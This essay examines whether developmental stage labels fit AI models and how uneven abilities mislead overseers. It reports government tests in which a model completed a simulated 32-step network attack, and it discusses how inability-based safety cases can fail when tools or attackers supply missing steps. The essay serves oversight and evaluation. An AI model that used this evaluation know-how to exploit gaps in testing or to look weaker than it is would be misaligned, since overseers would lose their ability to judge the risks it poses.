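The argument for placing the model at stage 11 in version A is that we should treat it as we would treat a person. A blind transport planner might ask a colleague how many stops the map shows and then reason exactly as the model did. Nobody would say that she reasons at a lower stage because she can't see the map. Commons designed his theory to avoid claims about what goes on in the mind, so it provides no obvious grounds for placing the model lower than the planner.

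The planner can count many things by touch or by ear, but we don't know whether the model can count reliably by any means. This difference matters for Commons's claim that practice on simpler tasks has to come first. Either the model has practised counting somewhere in its training, or the claim doesn't hold for machines.

A supporter of this position can correctly reply that the formula doesn't include practice. But then "stage 11" means only that the model solved an order 11 problem, which gives the council no reason to trust the model with the map.

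### How people score a text for stage

Before applying the formula, someone has to decide whether the model completed the task. This is easy with a sum and harder with an argument in prose. Commons and colleagues tell scorers to divide an interview into numbered statements and see how the speaker combines them. Two order 9 statements can form one at order 10, and two or more of those can form a system at order 11. The speaker also has to give reasons, because scorers leave out bare assertions. For the bus argument, a scorer's notes might look like this:

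| Statement | Order |
|---|---|
| Some routes have many stops and some have few | 9 |
| If a route has fewer stops, the bus gets round faster | 10 |
| If stops are further apart, people walk further | 10 |
| So closing stops helps only on routes that have many of them | 11 |

The scorer then gives the whole argument the order of its most integrative statement, which here is 11. Commons and colleagues ignore the rest mainly on the grounds that lower-order statements would distort the score and that every higher-order statement requires lower-order ones anyway.

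The second reason explains why the score can't reveal a missing skill. The scorer assumes from the quality of the argument that the speaker can count, without checking. This is a safe assumption about an adult who can discuss the spacing of bus stops, but it can't help settle whether a model can argue without being able to count, because it presupposes that anyone who argues well can count.

Under the manual, scorers also check whether a conclusion is correct by the standards of the stage of reasoning behind it. A scorer who reads the model's answer in version B without seeing the map will find a sound argument that starts with 12 stops and ends with closing half of them, and may well give it full marks. So the text could score 11 even though the model failed the task.

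Commons and colleagues do recommend giving people several tasks in several domains, including easy ones, to avoid underrating someone who has faced only tasks that are too hard. But as with Ben, failing the easy tasks doesn't lower the score.

They are also inconsistent about how well one score predicts other abilities. In one place they call uneven performance across domains normal, and in another they predict that people generally perform uniformly across them. If the prediction is right, a scorer can infer a good deal about a person from one interview. Uneven results like those on BabyVision and MathVision make that inference much riskier for AI models.

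### A program that writes at every stage

A study of another stage theory shows that the stage assigned to a text can be only loosely tied to its writer. Robert Kegan, an American psychologist, described how people develop in the way they make sense of themselves and others. At his Stage 3, people rely on what those around them expect. At Stage 4 they judge by values they have worked out for themselves, and at Stage 5 they can consider several such systems of values at once. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) wrote 20 sentence openings, such as "When a promise is broken...", for people or models to complete. A rater then reads all 20 answers and assigns a stage.

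They first gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 23 imaginary people between Stage 2 and Stage 5 and asked it to answer as each of them would. Two human raters read a sample of 46 sets of answers, and their joint rating was never more than half a stage from the intended one. Since a single program can write convincingly at any of these stages, a rater can't infer the writer's stage from the text. The program may still have a stage of its own, as a novelist who writes a child's diary does.

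The researchers also had 29 models answer without being assigned a role. Gemini rated most of the leading current models between Stage 4 and halfway to Stage 5, and put OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2023, at Stage 2. Newer models generally scored higher. No human checked these ratings, and people find such texts hard to rate. When three raters read the answers of 83 real people, all three agreed on the rating for only 23.

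Xiao and colleagues claim to have found only "stage-like structure" in the responses, and they explicitly decline to attribute human stages to the models. Their results can't be converted into orders of hierarchical complexity, because Kegan's stages concern how people interpret their lives, not how the steps of a task fit together.

### Writing an argument and reciting one

An actor can deliver a lawyer's closing speech, a text of a high order, without coordinating the evidence, because the scriptwriter has already done that. He only has to remember the words, and Commons puts imitating a sequence at order 5. A transcript of the speech would look the same whether the speaker had coordinated the evidence himself or memorized the words.

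Commons and colleagues noticed a milder form of this in people and called it downward assimilation. A person gives an answer from a higher stage than the reasons they offer for it, perhaps because they are attracted to an argument they couldn't have come up with. Scorers can catch this by looking at the reasons, but a language model can easily get past this check because its training text usually contains the reasons along with the answer. Transport planners have argued about the spacing of bus stops for decades, for example, so a model was probably trained on many versions of the argument.

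The manual treats freely worded answers as especially trustworthy, on the grounds that they almost always represent the person answering. That claim is doubtful even for people, and we can't assume it holds for a program that answers as 23 different characters.

A model can hardly have memorized advice about this particular route, but it could fit a familiar argument to the council's question without weighing the effects of closing stops. The council can test for this by asking again with a third bus. With 12 stops and two buses, closing half the stops shortens the average trip by 0.3 minutes. With three buses, waits are already shorter, so closing stops saves less time and the average trip becomes about 0.2 minutes longer. A model that only repeats the usual advice has no basis for changing it, while one that works through the effects should find that the third bus reverses the result. Finding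 this reversal would be much better evidence of order 11 performance than a fluent essay.

### What Commons said about machines

Commons puts computers at order 0, where a human-written program manipulates zeros and ones and doesn't generalise. This describes a language model poorly. People wrote the program that trains it, but nobody wrote rules for arguing about buses. The chips that run the model do manipulate zeros and ones, but that explains its arguments no better than signals between cells explain the planner's.

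Commons made a similar distinction in *Intelligent Control with Hierarchical Stacked Neural Networks* (Commons and White, 2014), a US patent based on a 2002 application. He and White say that expert systems have no intelligence. Such systems follow rules their creators set in advance and can't learn to solve other problems. Neural networks can learn, but Commons and White thought that existing ones lacked the brain's way of building complex actions out of simpler ones.

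Their solution was a stack of separate networks, each handling tasks of one order. In a shop, for example, the lowest network detects changes in the light and the next one tracks movement. Higher networks identify people and goods, and the top one determines whether someone is heading for the exit with something they haven't paid for. Training starts with the lowest network, whose output then trains the next, and the orders "cannot be skipped".

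However, a stack can begin at any order. One that begins at order 8 would receive its counts and sums from outside, as the model does in version A. The rule forbids gaps only between the stack's lowest and highest networks. So even a machine designed around the theory can work at the higher orders without doing all the lower-order work itself.

The short commentary *A complete theory of tests for a theory of mind* (2004) claims that stacked neural networks can learn anything a person can. In *Hyper Smart Developmentally Based Stacked Neural Networks*, Leite and Commons predict that androids built on the same principles will be at least as smart as humans.

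In the patent, Commons and White were less optimistic about other designs. They wrote that existing networks could recognise letters and play chess but couldn't give higher levels of meaning to speech or work out complex relationships. Developers of language models train one large network on nursery rhymes and physics papers together instead of following the patent's plan. The network still learns to handle complex relationships fairly well. Either a machine doesn't need to learn the orders one at a time, or a network can form something like those orders without a designer separating them.

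### No, because nothing has been integrated

A Piagetian would not place the model at a higher stage even in version A, because the model's argument relies on the council's ability to count rather than its own.

Luo, Li and Deng (2025) defend a modern version of this view in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*. All three also worked on CoreCognition, so their main evidence about AI models is not independent of it. They note that many researchers have dropped the word "stage", largely because studies disagree about when children acquire each ability. They keep the idea of grounding, in which children build complex abilities on simpler ones in the same area. For example, learning to see things from someone else's position prepares a child to understand what other people intend.

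They use this idea to connect two weaknesses of language models. Models fail at things people find easy (Moravec's paradox), and their performance on hard tasks can drop sharply after a small change to the question. They argue that if the hard skill doesn't rest on simpler ones, nothing keeps it reliable when the details change. This is a good explanation because it predicts that a model that can't count the stops will also lose track of the argument if the council renames the streets or mentions an irrelevant road closure.

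Luo and colleagues consider three reasons why models might lack core knowledge:

- Babies may be born with faculties for objects, number and space that no developer has built into a model.
- The knowledge may be in the network but spread so thinly over it that the model can't retrieve it.
- Models meet simple and advanced material at the same time, whereas children start with the simple.

They conclude that none of these makes it impossible for a language model to acquire core knowledge. They suggest training models on very large numbers of simulated experiments from child psychology, such as Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child looks at a model landscape and picks the photograph that shows what a doll sees from another side.

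The second reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing has been integrated. If the model has the knowledge but struggles to retrieve it, it has a performance problem, and some of its arguments may draw on that knowledge even when it fails a direct question. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly used its count of characters to predict line breaks, though no one had asked it for a number.

Some evidence also suggests that models have a kind of internal hierarchy. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) divides two small open models, Gemma2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, into "parcels" and sorts those linked to particular abilities into four levels. The lowest level covers attention and access to information, the third abstract reasoning, and the fourth practical and social uses. Parcels at the lower levels had more connections to the rest of the network, and those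 at the higher levels covered a broader range of meanings. One would expect this pattern if advanced functions reuse a shared foundation. But many connections don't prove that a model uses a particular ability when it makes a particular argument. Both models also handle only text, so these results can't show whether a multimodal model connects its arguments with visual information from a map.

Luo and colleagues admit that their explanation depends on some similarity between how models and people build abilities. It fails if robust reasoning is multiply realizable, meaning that quite different mechanisms can produce it. Sensitivity to small changes could also just be a sign of recall, no matter how well the model can count.

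### An uneven profile instead of a stage

Demetriou and colleagues called their four models "savant-like". This suggests describing a model by an ability profile, which gives a separate result for each kind of task, instead of by a stage. The model in the bus example would get a high score for arguments with several variables and a low one for counting from maps. The profile keeps the low score, which the stage formula discards. The patient who kept his algebra but lost his simple sums is also much easier to describe by listing what he could and couldn't do than by choosing a stage.

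The word "savant" is misleading for ChatGPT, though. Savants have one outstanding skill, such as naming the weekday for any date, and often have serious difficulties in most other areas. ChatGPT's results were closer to the reverse, with high scores in most areas and low scores in a few. DeepSeek, which was perfect at algebra and poor at spatial problems, fits the word better.

A profile also doesn't show how the abilities work together. Suppose the model argues correctly 95% of the time when it has the right count, and counts correctly 30% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 28.5%, but its success rate in version B could be much higher. Counts of 8 or 9 lead to the same advice as 10, so a model that usually counts too few stops would usually give the right advice. The council would have to test version B directly and enter the result separately. With enough such entries, the profile becomes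 an accurate list of tasks the model has passed and failed, but it doesn't explain those results.

### Do human labels apply to machines?

The other three positions are based on the assumption that an account of human thinking can reasonably describe a model. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) question the extent to which models can be compared to humans. They discuss mental abilities in general rather than stages, but their argument also applies to stages.

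Millière and Rathkopf accept that we have to start from human abilities, because we have no other clear examples of thinking in language. But they think these abilities should guide what we look for, not set conditions that a machine must meet. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method, whereas a model that has only memorized a huge table of sums can't. A method should be judged by how well it generalises. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a method just because it isn't ours.

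This challenges the Piagetian position. If a model's argument holds up whenever the council changes the number of buses, the length of the loop or the walking speed, it is unclear why it should matter that the model didn't build the argument on counting, as a child would. A Piagetian can answer that integration is part of what they mean by a stage, but that only explains how they use the word. To show that the missing foundation affects the model's reasoning, they would have to show that arguments without it fail in cases where arguments with it hold up.

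Millière and Rathkopf also discuss a dispute in which counting was the main issue. In one kind of analogy problem, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to work out that MNO becomes MNQ. Models did well on such problems but worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting places along an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly without a program to help. On this view, counting was an extra demand, so the failure showed little about the models' ability to reason by analogy.

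The council likewise has to decide what it is testing before it can interpret the model's failure on version B. If it wants to know whether the model can weigh several variables, counting the stops is an extra demand, and version A is the fairer test. But if it wants a model that can plan routes from maps, counting is part of the job, and version B is the right test.

A miscount can also come from interference. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still got new sums wrong, because memorized answers got in the way until later in training. A model could similarly count 10 stops but answer 12 because it was trained on an old timetable that listed 12.

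Someone who wants to defend a model could blame every failure on an extra demand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this risk and its opposite. Anthropomorphism is seeing human abilities in a model too readily, while anthropodenial, primatologist Frans de Waal's term, is dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human. A reasonable safeguard is to judge people and models by the same rule. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes this point about grammar, where researchers have excused people's mistakes as slips but expected near-perfect scores from models. If the council would forgive a tired planner for counting 12 stops, it should also give the model a second try.

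### Which disagreements are about facts?

Suppose further tests show that the bus model works the argument out for itself, adjusts its advice correctly whenever the council changes a detail, and can't count the stops on any map. A follower of Commons would put it at stage 11 for this kind of argument. A Piagetian would still say that it hasn't reached a higher stage, because it lacks the lower ability that the stage should contain. They would agree about everything the model can and can't do and disagree only about what "stage" means.

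Other disagreements would survive a ban on the word:

| Question | Why people could expect different answers |
|---|---|
| Did the model work out the argument or recite it? | Giving credit for the task assumes that it worked the argument out, but the text looks the same either way |
| Does the argument break down when small details change? | Luo and colleagues expect this from a model without the basic abilities, while Millière and Rathkopf leave open that an unfamiliar method could be just as robust |
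| Does the model use any counting of its own when it argues? | "Nothing has been integrated" implies that it doesn't, but a model may use knowledge that it can't report |
| Would training in basic abilities make the advanced ones more reliable? | Luo and colleagues expect so, but if the advanced abilities have another basis, it may make no difference |

The two meanings of "stage" also support different predictions. If a council is told that a model is at stage 11 in Commons's sense, it knows that the model has completed at least one task of that order. If the model were at a higher stage in Piaget's sense, it would also have the abilities of the lower stages, so the council could expect it to count the stops correctly. It is a mistake to assign a model a stage in Commons's sense because it wrote a good essay, and then assume it has the lower abilities that Piaget's sense implies.

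## What does the uncertainty mean for people who oversee AI?

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it can do, checking its work and deciding how much to rely on it. The council in the bus example does this when it considers the model's advice, and so does a government laboratory that tests new models for dangerous abilities. Both have to make these judgments before psychologists agree on what a stage is.

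Overseers may trust a model that argues well and not check whether it counted correctly. They may also see a model fail a puzzle that a six-year-old can solve and conclude that it is too limited to do any harm. Both errors assume that a model can't have an advanced ability without all the simpler ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a team that included over 100 independent experts, explains why the ladder of stages is a poor guide. It calls current systems' abilities "jagged" because they can answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count objects in a picture or reason about physical space. It also warns that people rely too much on wrong answers that sound fluent and confident. Its evidence ends in December 2025, before the large rise in BabyVision scores, so some of its examples may be out of date.

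### What a failed counting test tells you

A counting test is informative about adults because nearly everyone with advanced abilities passes it. In an invented example, 100 people have some advanced ability, such as planning a complicated project, and 100 don't. If 1% of the first group and 40% of the second fail a counting test, only one of the 41 people who fail has the ability. A failure therefore lowers the overseer's estimate of the chance that a person has the ability from 50% to about 2%.

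Now suppose the test-takers are models, 100 with the ability and 100 without it, and that 30% of those with it fail, along with 40% of those without it. Of the 70 models that fail, 30 have the ability, or about 43%.

| Invented example | Fail despite having the ability | Fail and lack the ability | Chance of the ability after a failure | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 40% | 2% | 62% |
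| Models | 30% | 40% | 43% | 54% |

With these numbers, a model would have to fail about 13 separate counting tests to provide as much evidence against it as one failure provides against a person. Those failures would also have to be independent, which they wouldn't be if the image encoder lost the same kind of detail every time.

An overseer's confidence before the test also matters. If an overseer is already 90% sure that a model has the ability, perhaps because it has planned several projects, a failed counting test should only lower that confidence to 87%. If a person failed the same test, it would fall from 90% to 18%.

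Nobody knows the real rates for models. To estimate them, researchers would have to give many models both tests, and the rates would differ between advanced abilities. If the advanced task includes counting as a step, a failure to count correctly should weigh heavily against a model, as it does against a person. The invented 30% is more plausible for tasks that don't involve counting or that supply the numbers.

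### What people expect after seeing one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely.

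They then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One of its predictions illustrates the reasoning behind false reassurance: a right answer to an easy question about colour barely affects what people expect on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to change their minds.

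The researchers also scored how well people's expectations matched what eight models could do:

score = average of [yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] ÷ average of [y + α(1 − y)],

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the predicted human estimate that it will be correct, and α is the weight on questions the model gets wrong. With α = 1, the score suits someone who would use the model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. With α = 99, it suits someone who would want to be 99% sure. The table shows three of the models.

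| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the lowest threshold and worst at the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes matter more, because people become too confident in them.

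The formula gives only weak support for that conclusion. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − b over the questions the model gets wrong. Dividing by the second average cancels GPT-4's advantage of getting fewer wrong. A score of 0.379 means people would give GPT-4 a roughly 60% chance of being right on the questions it fails, and Alpaca's figure is within a couple of points. So the result mainly shows that people who have seen one answer can't tell which questions a model will fail, whether the model is strong or weak.

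One possible explanation, from Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), is that people assume whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. On 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% right and people averaged 67%, but ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants predicting its answers still expected it to do worse on the harder problems. Difficulty affected their predictions about ChatGPT about half as much as it affected predictions about another person, when it shouldn't have affected the ChatGPT predictions at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

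A second experiment showed how this leads to misplaced trust. Participants assigned each of 60 problems, half easy and half hard, to a human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose a policy for another 20 problems.

| Policy | Success on easy problems | Success on hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Humans for everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
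| Humans for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |

When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for everything. They had seen it beat people by a wide margin on the hard problems, and many apparently inferred that it was better at the easy ones too. When the researchers presented the same AI as a nameless "black box", only 15% made this mistake, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the change costs nothing, and a council could easily ask its supplier for an assistant that is less like a chatbot.

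Dreyfuss and Raux also found the opposite error outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Most of its answers were good, but the researchers showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some of its useless ones. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were odd, such as answering with a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless, but 39% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot after seeing the odd mistakes, compared with 49% after the understandable ones.

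Later experiments suggest that this effect is real but often small. In the three experiments reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed a person who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see.

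Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected an AI tool's errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no clear sign of this. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and could earn 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams changed the bids by only about a cent, which could well be due to chance.

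In a questionnaire, people who had seen easy mistakes did lower their expectations of AI more (p = .036). That appears to be a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about .07. The experiment was also a mild version of the problem, because a three-box diagram is not much easier than a seven-box one. Participants saw a summary of the tool's errors before they bid, which may have drawn their attention to the total. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool with unusual weaknesses as long as they can learn what those are.

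People take time to learn an AI system's weaknesses. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The assistant's accuracy differed by task. People who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they changed their estimates of its accuracy only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

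Users can sensibly carry over some expectations from one task to the next, since a better model usually does better at most things. Biswas and colleagues are too strict in thinking that a rational user would start afresh with each task. But people seem to carry over too much. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after they have seen evidence against this.

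All these experiments measured how well people thought an AI would do or whether they would use it. None tested whether a childish mistake made the AI seem less dangerous. The evidence for misplaced trust is therefore more direct than the evidence for false reassurance, which depends on the assumption that people who expect an AI to fail at useful work also expect it to fail at harmful work.

### An attack in 32 steps

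The clearest reason to worry about false reassurance comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported on a new Anthropic model. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

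Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI didn't report how the model does on children's puzzles, so the test doesn't show a single system with both the strength and the weakness. But an attack of this kind consists largely of reading text, writing code and issuing commands. A model could do all of that and still lose track of a ball hidden under one of three cups. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

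The test conditions also helped the model. AISI told it to attack and gave it access to a network that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems, but that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A 30% success rate would be useless in an accountant but may be enough for an attacker who can try again, unless defenders notice the first failure and block later attempts. Still, overseers will set the wrong threshold if they judge how dangerous a system is by whether it is reliable.

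### What a claim of inability has to show

Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it is too weak to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and sets out what it has to establish:

- A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has worked out how someone could cause unacceptable harm with the system if it had no restrictions.
- The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them can't carry out those plans either.
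- The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them.
- This training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
- The system will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it.
- The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans to compete with real users and with the system itself.

A children's puzzle can't serve as a proxy task for a network attack, because a system that fails the puzzle could still carry out the attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this standard to computer crime. The developer has to show that the system can't raise someone without technical skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. Proxy tasks are adequate only if failing them means this risk is of no concern.

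Component dependence does let overseers rule out a harm if every route to it includes a particular step that the system can't do and whose result it can't get elsewhere. The last condition is very hard to meet, because an attacker can supply the missing step, just as the council supplied the number of stops. Overseers therefore have to assess the system together with the people and tools around it, which in practice means testing the dangerous task or the closest safe imitation of it.

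The simulated attack in "The Last Ones" should be easier than a real one because the network is undefended and the target is clear. A model that fails it is unlikely to break into a defended network, so failing it is better evidence of inability than failing a harder simulation would be. For the same reason, passing it is weaker evidence that a model could carry out a real attack.

Even a fair test needs enough attempts. A model that would succeed 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. To rule out a success rate of 3% or higher with the same confidence, a tester needs about 100 failures in a row. More computing time can also change the result. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

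An ordinary test also doesn't show what a determined attacker could get out of a model. One developer promises to use better prompts, further training and tools to avoid underestimating its models, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the developer never shows that this effort would match an attacker's. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that doing so is difficult because results depend heavily on the examples and prompts used. An inability argument is therefore best treated as a provisional claim about one version of a system under stated conditions.

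### One repair, several new abilities

A weak basic skill can hold back many advanced tasks at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three harmful tasks each take ten steps and share one of them. A model does the other nine steps correctly 99% of the time but the shared step only 2% of the time. Its chance of completing any given task is 0.99⁹ × 0.02, or 1.8%, so a tester who tries each task ten times will most likely record no success on any given one. If the developer fixes only the shared step, so that the next version does it correctly 99% of the time, the chance rises to 90% for each of the three harmful tasks.

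AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", may be a real example. It involves operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the sections about ordinary office computers. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model, with the same name, had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. AISI didn't explain what had changed. Anyone who had taken the April failure as proof that the model couldn't complete the simulation would have been wrong within weeks.

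Giving an AI system a tool can have the same effect as repairing a skill it lacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may pose different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools than it had during testing. A program that counts objects in photographs is harmless on its own, but it lets the system complete any plan that had failed only because the system couldn't count those objects.

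Stage theorists have particular reason to take this seriously, because if training in the basics improves advanced work in general, as Luo, Li and Deng expect, it will improve harmful work too. If it doesn't, the repair affects only tasks that contain the repaired step. Either way, testers should retest the dangerous tasks after a repair, as well as the repaired skill. It also helps to record where each failed attempt stopped, because if a model always gets stuck on the same step, testers know which repair to watch for.

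### A profile in place of a stage label

An ability profile guards against both errors better than a stage label, but only if each entry includes the test conditions. The table arranges AISI's results for Mythos Preview this way.

| Task | Conditions | April 2026 | May 2026, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking exercises | Single skills in isolation | 73% | Not given |
| "The Last Ones" | Network access, no defenders | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
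| "Cooling Tower" | Network access, no defenders | Not completed | 3 of 10 |
| A well-defended network | – | Not tested | Not tested |

The last row is as important as the others because a stage label or an average doesn't show what nobody has tested, and readers tend to guess the missing results from the rest.

Profiles have their own problems, starting with the choice of which abilities to list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no widely accepted classification of AI abilities, so policymakers have to piece together a picture from many different tests. Li and colleagues counted tool use as an advanced ability, which showed how much such a choice can affect the result. According to *FUSE* (2026), existing tests of dangerous abilities tend to cover one ability or one company's models, or to report separate measurements that can't be combined into one profile.

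A row can also hide a lot of unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as an information problem. In Gans's model, an AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates between them, so it is accurate near a known point and unreliable in a wide gap. A user needs to know how reliable the AI is on one question but usually sees only an average. In the bus example, a council that saw a score of 80% for reading maps still wouldn't know whether the AI would read the council's own map correctly. Gans finds that someone who can tell where the gaps are may benefit from an AI that isn't worth using blindly, but that locating the gaps can be slow. Adding rows makes a profile more precise, but more rows take longer to test and read, and a new version of the AI can make them all out of date.

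### Checking steps, formats and consequences

An overseer can also test the steps inside a task, which is the quickest way to find out why a model went wrong. But as the problems with school mathematics and the Tower of Hanoi showed, a failed step may be a slip, and a model may reach the answer without using that step. Passing every step also doesn't guarantee that a model can do the whole task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists this among the ways an evaluation can fail, because important behaviour may emerge only when the components work together. AISI built its simulated attacks for the same reason, after finding that exercises in single skills gave little evidence of whether a model could link dozens of them.

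Repeating a test in several formats shows whether the presentation is hiding an ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends giving the same questions in paired formats and predicts that multiple-choice tests alone will misjudge dangerous knowledge. It is harder to decide what to do when the results differ. Suppose a model scores 25% on a test given as a PDF, 60% as a photograph and 95% as a typed description. Someone assessing danger should use the 95%, since an attacker will use whichever format works. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model should use the score for the format it will be given in practice. Averaging the three scores to get 60% would mislead both of them. A model that fails in every tested format might also still succeed in another, since no one can test every possible format.

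Checking an argument's concrete consequences is often the easiest protection against misplaced trust. With 20 minutes of driving and a minute at each stop, the model's count of 12 stops implies that a bus should take 32 minutes to complete the loop. Any driver could tell the council that it takes 30, which would expose the miscount without anyone looking at the map. The same check would have exposed a count of 8, even though the advice based on that count happened to be right.

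Checking an argument's consequences works because the overseer knows something that the model didn't use. It helps much less with an argument about whether promises bind, which implies nothing that people could confirm from experience. Some consequences also appear too late to be useful. If a model argues that a bridge will carry heavier lorries, the council shouldn't test the claim by letting them cross. A correct prediction can also come from a bad argument, so checking several different consequences gives better evidence than checking one.

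### When a single label still helps

Most people who make decisions about AI won't read a 40-row table. A head teacher choosing software, or a minister with ten minutes before a vote, needs a summary and will make one up if specialists don't provide it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users tend to make yes-or-no judgments about whether a language model can do something. A label from someone who has read the table is likely to be better than such a judgment.

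Labels are also good for showing change. AISI summarises a model's hacking ability by the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. A government can plan around that figure much more easily than around a hundred separate results. AISI also words such numbers responsibly, by stating the conditions under which they apply. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

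Even this careful measure could soon no longer show the limit of Mythos Preview's ability, because the model completed all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI warns against reading any single result as a precise measure of ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that uneven performance makes these systems hard to assess with a single metric.

A stage number is a worse label than AISI's because it suggests abilities nobody has tested. Broader scales can have the same fault. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one whose top level is a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. By definition, a system at that level could count bus stops, but at lower levels, a label for general ability doesn't show which tasks the system fails.

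A single label also has to be based on a model's best results, its worst or something in between, and the two errors call for opposite choices. Commons's stage formula uses the best result, which suits someone looking for danger but would encourage the council to trust the map reading. A label based on the worst result would protect the council but make a capable attacker look harmless. Two short statements would serve non-specialists better than either label. For the model in the bus example, they might be "can weigh several effects when someone supplies the figures" and "check any number it reads from a map".
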